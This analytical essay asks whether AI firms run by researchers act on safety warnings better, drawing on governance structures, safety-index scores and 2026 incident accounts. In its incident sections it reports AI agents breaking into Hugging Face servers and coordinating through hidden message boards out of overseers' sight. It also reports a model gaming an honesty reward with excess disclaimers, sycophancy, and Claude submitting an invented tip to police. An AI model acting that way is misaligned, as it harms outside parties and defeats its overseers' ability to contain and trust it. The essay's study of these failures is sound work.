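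Below the board, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of new models. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts rate AI firms, urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override this group. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did the underlying work of assessing catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI says the team still exists. In November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that evaluators from four outside organizations would work on site to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring.

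Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust has no direct say over releases. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public in November, explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. An entity belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In that case, the trust could probably dismiss Amodei only if the employees didn't object.

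Vacancies can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-person board, and that the chief executive could break ties. If those three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three, including Amodei, had wanted to release it, Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

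*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees in October 2026. A fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. Besides Stubbs, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

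The board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan is a physician who has spent years developing products that need clinical trials before sale.

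Google and Meta give outsiders less power. In 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal councils, one that reviews projects for responsibility and safety, and another, under its co-founder Shane Legg, for risks from very capable AI. Legg is an AI researcher who has worried about those risks for many years. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' consent. Meta's 2025 safety framework left the final judgment about a model's risk to senior decision-makers inside the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its board can't easily overrule him. (Meta's well-known Oversight Board reviews decisions about content on its social networks and has no power over the release of AI models.)

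OpenAI's chief executive therefore comes from business, but its overseers include AI researchers. Anthropic is led by a researcher and overseen mostly by generalists. Comparing only the chief executives misses this difference in oversight. The study of bank boards suggests that Anthropic's generalists might ask basic questions that experts would skip. They might also defer to Amodei, who knows far more about AI than they do.

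### What the safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine firms. (Microsoft wasn't one of them.) They considered 37 indicators in six areas:

- tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks
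- current harms, including safety incidents and military use
- written frameworks for managing risk
- "existential safety", meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance, including protection for whistleblowers
- openness with information and public statements about risk

Each reviewer graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0. The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The 2026 scores use evidence up to June 3, so Google DeepMind's score reflects the firm under Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience.

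| Firm | Leader | Research career? | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Altman | No | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Wang | No | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Zhang | Yes | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Wu | No | Not rated | 0.87 |
| xAI | Musk | No | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Liang | No | 0.37 | 0.47 |
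| Mistral | Mensch | Yes | Not rated | 0.33 |

In 2026 the four firms with researchers in charge averaged 1.47 and the other five averaged 1.12. This small advantage depends on how a few people are classified. If Liang counts as a researcher because his name is on some of DeepSeek's research papers, the averages become 1.27 and 1.28. If Pichai rather than Hassabis counts as the leader of Google's AI work, they become 1.29 and 1.27. Without Anthropic, the researcher-led firms score slightly lower than the others.

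Chance could also easily produce the gap. Of the 126 ways to choose four firms out of nine, 37 (29%) give the chosen four at least as large an advantage as the researcher-led firms have. The result could pass the usual 5% threshold only if researchers led all three of the top-scoring firms, but Altman, who isn't counted as a researcher, leads the second. Even that result wouldn't show that the researchers had caused the high scores.

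The scores also changed in ways that a leader's training can't explain. xAI's score fell by almost half within a year under the same chief executive. The drop may be partly because xAI didn't answer the Institute's questionnaire in 2026, though it had before. The list of indicators changed between editions, so small changes in score mean little.

A more serious problem is that the index mostly measures what firms disclose and promise. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't always distinguish poor safety from poor transparency and has to take companies' official reports as truthful. Researchers are used to publishing, so firms they run might score well for openness even if they responded to warnings no better than other firms. By the index's count, Anthropic had published 46 technical papers on AI safety by the end of May 2026, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba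 4. The other four firms had published none. Two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, are run by researchers, so having a researcher in charge doesn't guarantee that a firm will publish safety research.

The index is also partly circular for this purpose. One indicator is whether company leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A leader who often talks about danger therefore raises the firm's score without making any safety decisions. The most relevant indicator is whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, but the Institute publishes only one combined grade for governance. Anthropic's governance grade was a B and OpenAI's a C, while Z.ai and Mistral, both led by researchers, got Fs.

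### Mission, country and age

Several other differences between the firms go with much larger gaps in their scores:

| How to divide the nine firms | Average of the first group | Average of the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with a research career / other leaders | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| Founders set out to develop AI safely / other firms | 2.32 | 0.75 |
| American-owned / Chinese or European | 1.78 | 0.64 |
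| Started before 2023 / started in 2023 | 1.67 | 0.48 |

The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all said early on that they wanted to develop powerful AI safely, and those firms hold the top three places. Among the three, the two led by researchers averaged 2.34, compared with 2.28 for OpenAI. Among the other six, the researcher-led firms did slightly worse than the rest, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.83. These figures suggest that a firm's founding mission matters rather than its leader's training, but this comparison is also fragile because it depends on how xAI is classified. Musk had warned about AI for years before starting xAI, and if it is counted in the first group, the researcher-led firms' lead there grows to 2.34 against 1.47.

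It's also hard to separate the effect of a firm's mission from that of its leader. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and its mission reflects their views. If their research experience led them to those views, adjusting for the mission would remove part of the effect of their expertise. If they already cared about safety and became AI researchers for that reason, their expertise may have had no effect. This is a version of the matching problem, except that these founders chose the firm instead of a board choosing them.

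A firm's home country affects both its conduct and what outsiders can see of it. Chinese firms can rely on government rules where American ones write their own, and the index's reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to China's regulatory environment. But Mistral, a French firm that has to comply with the European Union's AI law, received the lowest score. A firm's age may also matter, because safety teams and written policies take time to build. The three firms that received an F overall, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023.

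A study of thousands of firms could compare researcher-led firms with others of the same age and country and with similar missions. With nine firms, most such comparisons have no firm on one side. For example, the index has no French firm led by a non-researcher to compare with Mistral. Repeating the ratings every six months doesn't solve this, because the same nine firms mostly keep the same leaders. When DeepMind changed its leader in 2026, one researcher replaced another.

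All the scores are also low. No firm got better than a D+ for existential safety in 2026, and according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The leaders of those firms have very different backgrounds. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation for poor grades in the previous edition (Fortune (2025)). His explanation fits the view that competition and rules matter more than who is in charge, but he campaigns for regulation and might be expected to give it.

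### Experts don't agree about the danger

AI experts disagree about the technology's risks, so a leader's expertise alone doesn't show how worried they are. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

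Suppose two firms each picked a chief executive at random from these researchers. With 45% of them giving the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, the probability that the two would fall on opposite sides of that line is

2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50

so they would be about as likely to disagree as to agree. The survey dates from late 2023, and AI has advanced enormously since then, so opinions may have moved. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, or less.

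Field's survey of AI experts found a similar split between those who tended to see AI as a tool that people can control and those who tended to see it as an agent that might escape control. Even so, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who were less familiar with safety research tended to be less concerned, but unfamiliarity can't fully explain such disagreements, because some of the best-informed people in the field also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Hinton said in 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within about 30 years, and Bengio has also warned of catastrophe. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears as nonsense.

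The chief executives' public statements about AI risk differ in the same way. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Mensch is also a machine learning researcher, but the index's reviewers found that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier AI and at times dismisses them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Altman, who has no research career, told the council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Judging by their public statements alone, Amodei is closer to Altman than to Mensch. But the index's reviewers also found that leaders' public statements are an unreliable guide to how their firms behave, citing OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as examples.

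## How have AI firms treated warnings from their own staff and tests?

OpenAI, whose chief executive comes from business, and Anthropic, whose chief executive is a scientist, have each made considerable sacrifices to act on some internal warnings but did not act on others. The fullest accounts date from 2026, when AI models at several firms broke into other organizations' computers during tests and the firms had to explain how it happened. Those accounts seldom mention a chief executive weighing a warning. More often, on-call staff, reviewers or a security team decided what it meant.

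### Two early disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors also wanted Altman back, and within five days he returned as chief executive under a new board.

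OpenAI's board said it removed Altman over a lack of candor. Many people remember the episode as a fight about safety, and one insider described a split between Altman's commercial ambitions and the nonprofit mission that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, favored. But the employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe, and they told the directors, including Sutskever, that the board lacked the competence to oversee the company. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treated any particular warning, but it shows that a board with the formal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to make the removal last.

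Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, who has not had a research career, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities over many months. It fits the idea that leaders without research careers undervalue safety research, but it fits equally well with the idea that firms undervalue it when they are racing competitors.

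### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI later said that the update's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not cover it. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and afterwards called this the wrong decision.

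The A/B tests couldn't have settled the question. People tend to enjoy flattery, so it can raise a model's score on a test of how much they like it. Someone trained to design experiments might have seen that the good scores and the testers' unease were compatible. But OpenAI employs many people with that training, and it released the update anyway. Much like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a worry they couldn't quantify, while the figures looked fine.

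OpenAI also had a better excuse for going ahead than NASA did. A company can withdraw a chatbot update in a few days, so launching on thin evidence is more reasonable, as long as the harm in the meantime is small. OpenAI described the decision as the company's and didn't name the person who made it, so it is hard to connect the decision with anyone's background.

### What people at OpenAI saw before the July break-in

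In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. Some of the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for solutions to the test.

People at OpenAI had seen related behavior weeks earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert, and a Fortune report (2026) is the source for the July 17 inquiry.

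| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
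| July 5 | Heavy activity by agents had knocked out an internal service | The security team repaired the service, removed exposed credentials and let testing resume |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and found the next day that OpenAI's agents were responsible |

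The worst of the intrusion happened between July 11 and 13, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The security team acted quickly on July 5, but it treated the problem as a software fault and repaired the software. By July 8 the agents had found another way to leave messages for each other. OpenAI says that nobody had yet understood what the message board implied about the agents' behavior or the firm's ability to contain them. The team's diagnosis determined its response, as in the invented case of the model that switched off its monitor.

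This warning seems to have failed mainly at understanding, one of the four steps a warning has to get through. The people who handled it had technical expertise. Judging by their response, though, they may have had the wrong specialty, since finding a security flaw in a network takes different skills from working out why an AI model would try to use it.

The outside inquiry mostly covered events after the warnings of May, June and July 5. Two staff members from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own account is therefore almost the only evidence of what people knew earlier. The company had good reason to describe the events as an honest misunderstanding, because Alabama's attorney general had just sent it a subpoena. But it also published embarrassing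 details, including the June decision to let the test run. Several other states have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, which may eventually show how far up the company the warnings went.

### The pause and the Astra delay

After July 19, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this form of training, a model earns rewards for good results. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. Because the pause followed a public disaster, it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats a warning before anyone knows whether it is right.

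Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in, is a better test. In early August, internal evaluations suggested that Astra might be able to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets with little guidance. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety policy. It slowed development and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it released Astra only to a small group that included the US government. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was already "a certain number of weeks" late, partly because of the pause and partly because of extra safety work. A version of Astra was OpenAI's strongest public model by December, so the delay lasted months at most.

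The policy partly explains OpenAI's caution. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. As with NASA's crosswind limit, nobody had to argue for caution from scratch. Leaders could still overrule the Safety Advisory Group, however. If they had wanted to hurry, they could have called the results preliminary, which was true, and continued until someone proved that Astra was dangerous.

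Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the slowdown to reporters by saying that as the company trains more capable models, it wants to be extremely confident that it understands what they can do. Hambrick and Mason would expect a researcher to argue for caution at a firm whose chief executive isn't a researcher if the whole top management team matters more than its leader. It isn't known how much Pachocki's view influenced the decision.

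OpenAI also now expects the teams on duty to pause an activity that triggers an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It aims for its monitoring tools to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that continuing was safe. Lund and Boisjoly said NASA had reversed this burden of proof. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. How well the rule works will depend on how easily tired engineers facing a deadline can declare a false alarm.

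### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out. It gave no further details. The three researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from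 materials before sharing them.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly when the disclosure embarrasses it. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and how the company had treated other employees who shared similar material for reasons unrelated to safety.

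The effect on their colleagues doesn't depend on which account is true. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. OceanGate also cited confidentiality after it dismissed Lochridge, and its staff learned to keep quiet. Unlike OceanGate, OpenAI has agreed to host outside evaluators on site. They may hear concerns that employees no longer raise with managers, or, given what Korbak says happened, employees may be nervous about talking to them.

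### Early action and missed signs at Anthropic

The clearest examples of a firm acting on warnings before any public disaster are Anthropic's, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. For example, it gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. By spring, staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them. They also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of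 them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

Stopping most new features puts a firm at a disadvantage against its competitors, and no accident had forced Anthropic to do it. The company credits its security team with leading that effort, which suggests that specialists there can get other work set aside. It doesn't say what Amodei contributed.

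Other warnings at Anthropic came from automated monitors, which flagged faulty training tasks. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic thinks flaws of this kind may have contributed to its later incidents. The reviewers presumably knew the technology well, but they had a backlog, and seeing many false alarms leads people to expect more of them.

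Some signs went unnoticed. On July 30 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during hacking tests set up by an outside partner, which had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search, of about 141,000 test records, was incomplete. In August its staff found a fourth incident while collecting records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates that incident to January, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months. Anthropic had been checking only a sample of such tests, mostly after they had been run.

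The company then searched roughly 481 million records. It first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, then examined those more closely and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No chief executive, however well trained, could read that many records, so what a chief executive learns depends on the filters and the people who run them.

Anthropic publicly overstated how much it differed from OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with outside hacking tests of unreleased models.

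In October Anthropic went further over something much less harmful. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police treated it as spam, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report by the news site Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but hadn't told it not to submit forms.

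Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the July ones and said they had done minimal harm. It still turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. Anthropic seems to have treated a small failure as a sign of a larger one, which OpenAI's staff had failed to do in June. But Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to be careful, because it had already seen the summer's incidents, was due to give a briefing at the White House, and was a month away from selling shares.

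### Restricted releases

Anthropic also limits who can use its most capable models. Selected partners can use Claude Mythos, which runs without the usual safeguards against hacking. Everyone else gets Claude Fable, which in recent versions is the same underlying model with safeguards that block dangerous requests.

Restricting a release costs a firm less than delaying it, because the firm can still sell the safeguarded version to everybody. A restriction is therefore weaker evidence that leaders will give something up for safety. OpenAI made a similar compromise when it first released Astra to a small group of organizations that had a use for its defensive abilities. The two firms made these compromises within months of each other, under chief executives with very different careers.

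### Google and Meta

Google held back one chatbot and later launched another despite employees' objections, under the same chief executive. According to The Wall Street Journal, Google engineers had built a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but executives declined to release it, partly because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google launched its Bard chatbot in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tried Bard had urged the company not to launch it, and that the head of a review team had overruled colleagues who judged it unready. Google replied that a group of senior leaders had considered the risks and chosen a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

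Sundar Pichai ran Google throughout, so his training can't explain why the company became bolder. The success of ChatGPT is a much more likely reason. That explanation could be innocent, since Google may have learned from ChatGPT that the public could cope with a chatbot that made mistakes.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Much less is public about who noticed such incidents at Meta, Google DeepMind or xAI, and how their managers responded, than is known about OpenAI and Anthropic. That lack of information isn't evidence that the three companies handled the incidents well.

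### Doubts about models nobody has released

The most recent warning, reported in November 2026, is still unresolved. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two firms no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

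Staff at both firms fear that executives will choose profit over safety, and several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. In public, however, Altman has praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has called for slowing the frontier. If the employees are right, their leaders understand the warning in general terms but don't believe, or won't act on, what it implies for their own next model. But the two dozen sources are a small, self-selected part of two large workforces, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter.

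OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed one model's initial training to improve security. It also objected to keeping the strongest models for internal use, an idea some employees favor, arguing that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

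Unlike the accident reports, this warning was recorded before anyone knew whether it was justified. If the firms release the models and nothing goes wrong, it can still be counted as a possible false alarm.

### Which warnings become public?

Employees have a reason to tell reporters about a warning that managers overruled, and investigators look for such warnings after an accident. When managers act on a warning, for example by having engineers quickly fix a flaw that a tester found or by quietly dropping a product, people have little to complain about and reporters may have nothing to cover.

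Anthropic's discarded training run, for example, happened in February, but the company didn't describe it until six months later, in a post defending its record after the July incidents. On August 10, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier firm known to have slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. A count that day of precautions that slowed development would have included OpenAI's delay but missed Anthropic's month-long freeze.

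The size of this bias depends on how much a firm publishes. For example, two firms might each receive 100 serious warnings, act on 80 and overrule 20, with a quarter of the overruled warnings leaking. One firm might publish half the cases in which it acted, and the other almost none.

| | Open firm | Quiet firm |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings acted on | 80 | 80 |
| Warnings overruled | 20 | 20 |
| Acted on, and public | 40 | 2 |
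| Overruled, and public | 5 | 5 |
| Overruled share of public cases | 11% | 71% |

A firm that discloses little looks more reckless than an open one. As with the safety index, this could flatter firms run by researchers, who are in the habit of publishing. But withholding information can also make a firm look better. The press may report no overruled warnings at a firm whose staff are too frightened to talk, and a firm that writes its own history chooses which episodes to include.

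Warnings that managers overruled, and that no harm followed, are probably the least likely to become public. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether leaders who ignore warnings are reckless or are good at recognizing false alarms. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. To compare leaders, researchers would also need the logs to include concerns raised before any incident, and who decided how to handle them.

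### Do leaders' backgrounds sort the cases?

If a leader's training mattered a great deal, the warnings that firms acted on in time should cluster at the firms with technical leaders. The known cases don't divide that way:

| Firm and leader | Acted before serious harm | Did not act, or acted too late |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (start-ups and investing) | Slowed and restricted Astra | Launched the GPT-4o update; let the June test continue |
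| Anthropic (scientist) | Discarded training in February; froze training tasks in April | Dismissed flags on faulty tasks; missed the January incident |
| Google (engineer turned manager) | Withheld an early chatbot | Launched Bard over staff objections |

Counting these cases would be pointless because of how they became public. Each firm has acted on some warnings and not on others under the same leader, so something other than the leader's background must explain the difference. At OpenAI it was partly a written threshold and partly the shock of July, and at Google it was probably pressure from a competitor.

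The best evidence in favor of scientists as leaders is when the firms acted. Anthropic made costly changes in February and April, before the summer's break-ins became public, while OpenAI's first pause in development came after a break-in. The available record supports this difference, but the account of Anthropic's changes comes from Anthropic itself, and another firm might discard three days of training without thinking it worth reporting. Anthropic's founding mission may also have attracted staff who would have pressed for the same changes under a different chief executive.

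Most of the decisions in the table also can't be traced to a chief executive. On-call staff let the June test run, and reviewers dismissed Anthropic's flags. Almost all of these people at both firms were probably technical experts, whatever their chief executive had studied.

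## What does the research predict for AI firms, and do their choices fit?

Research on older industries suggests five predictions about frontier AI firms. For each one, the last column describes what researchers would observe if that prediction is wrong.

| Prediction | Finding behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders trained in research will favor ambitious research | Firms led by inventors filed more patents, especially in fields their chief executives knew | Researcher-led AI firms put no more into unproven methods than similar firms do |
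| A research background alone won't improve safety records, but operations or safety experience in the top team may | Device makers run by former researchers had about as many recalls as others; manufacturers with operations people at the top had fewer | Researcher-led firms have fewer serious incidents than firms with equally strong safety staff |
| Boards full of AI experts will do worse when the firm grows fast | Fast-growing local banks failed more often when bankers filled their boards | Fast-growing AI firms with expert boards stop more dangerous releases than firms with mixed boards |
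| Expert leaders will grasp technical warnings quickly but discount those that contradict their own judgment | In experiments, people who felt powerful, and sometimes people who felt expert, were less open to others' views | Expert leaders act on sound warnings just as often when they had expected the opposite |
| Pay, ownership and competition will move decisions whatever the leader's background | Recalls varied with chief executives' stock options and shareholdings | A firm keeps a costly safety promise while rivals catch up and its leaders' stakes grow |

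### How well do the findings carry over?

The prediction about ambitious research applies readily to AI firms, because the inventors in those studies also ran high-technology firms. But it hardly distinguishes AI firms from one another, since they all invest heavily in research. A narrower version is more useful. If leaders get more done in fields they know, a leader who has done safety research should get more of it published. Anthropic led in published safety papers under Amodei, which fits this prediction, but Google DeepMind came close under Demis Hassabis, who isn't known for safety research.

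The recall studies are harder to apply because AI has no settled safety standards, whereas regulators have a fairly clear idea of what makes a toy or a heart valve defective. California and the European Union have begun to set legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) has published a document on how it meets them, but its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. When a firm writes its own standards, its experts can change what counts as a defect.

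Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, provides an example. One threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross this threshold if they doubled the pace of research that would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace, because overall progress would be no faster than before. The company argued that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That is a reasonable technical argument, and it probably took experts to make it, but it could also delay when stricter rules apply.

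AI products also change within months, so detailed knowledge of last year's failures may soon be out of date. But an operations manager's habit of checking that a test environment is sealed and that somebody follows up the alerts should remain useful. Lapses of that kind contributed to the incidents of summer 2026, so I expect the findings about operations people to carry over to AI firms better than the recall figures.

 

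The finding about bank boards may well apply to AI firms, but the prediction can't yet be tested at OpenAI or Anthropic because few AI researchers sit on their boards. The prediction about discounted warnings has the weakest support, because no experiment involved real experts making high-stakes decisions in their own field.

Some of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders, which makes the prediction about pay, ownership and competition more plausible. A purely self-interested firm would delay a release only if

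chance of harm × size of harm × share the firm pays > cost of the delay

Suppose a delay costs $100 million and a flaw has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage. The average damage is $500 million, so society would gain from the delay. But if the firm expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, it compares $50 million with $100 million and releases the model. An expert who correctly raised the estimate from 1% to 1.5% wouldn't change the decision, because the firm's share would rise only to $75 million.

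### The same leaders under changing pressure

With so few AI firms, the most informative comparison is between a leader's decisions at different times. In simplified form,

policy = leader's background + pressure + knowledge + e

A leader's background stays the same from year to year, so it can't by itself explain a change in policy. It could still affect how strongly the leader reacts to pressure, but this comparison can't show whether it does.

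Anthropic's policy is useful evidence because the chief executive, Amodei, has a formal role in changing it. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose revisions, and the board approves them. Most known responses to individual warnings are much harder to connect with a chief executive.

| Date | Change in policy or conduct | Money and products |
|---|---|---|
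| February 2025 | Google DeepMind writes that its use of some safeguards may depend on other firms | Google pays for AI largely from its own profits |
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round two weeks earlier |
| May 2025 | Anthropic exempts more kinds of insider theft from a security standard | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard, eight days later |
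| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause whatever its rivals do | Anthropic raised money in the same quarter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in other cases, and gives its trust more say over outside reviews | Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares about a month later |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated research | The share sale was in preparation |
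| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Its shares had begun trading 11 days before the announcement |

The dates alone are weak evidence, because these firms raise money so often that almost any revision would fall near a deal. The firms' stated reasons are more informative.

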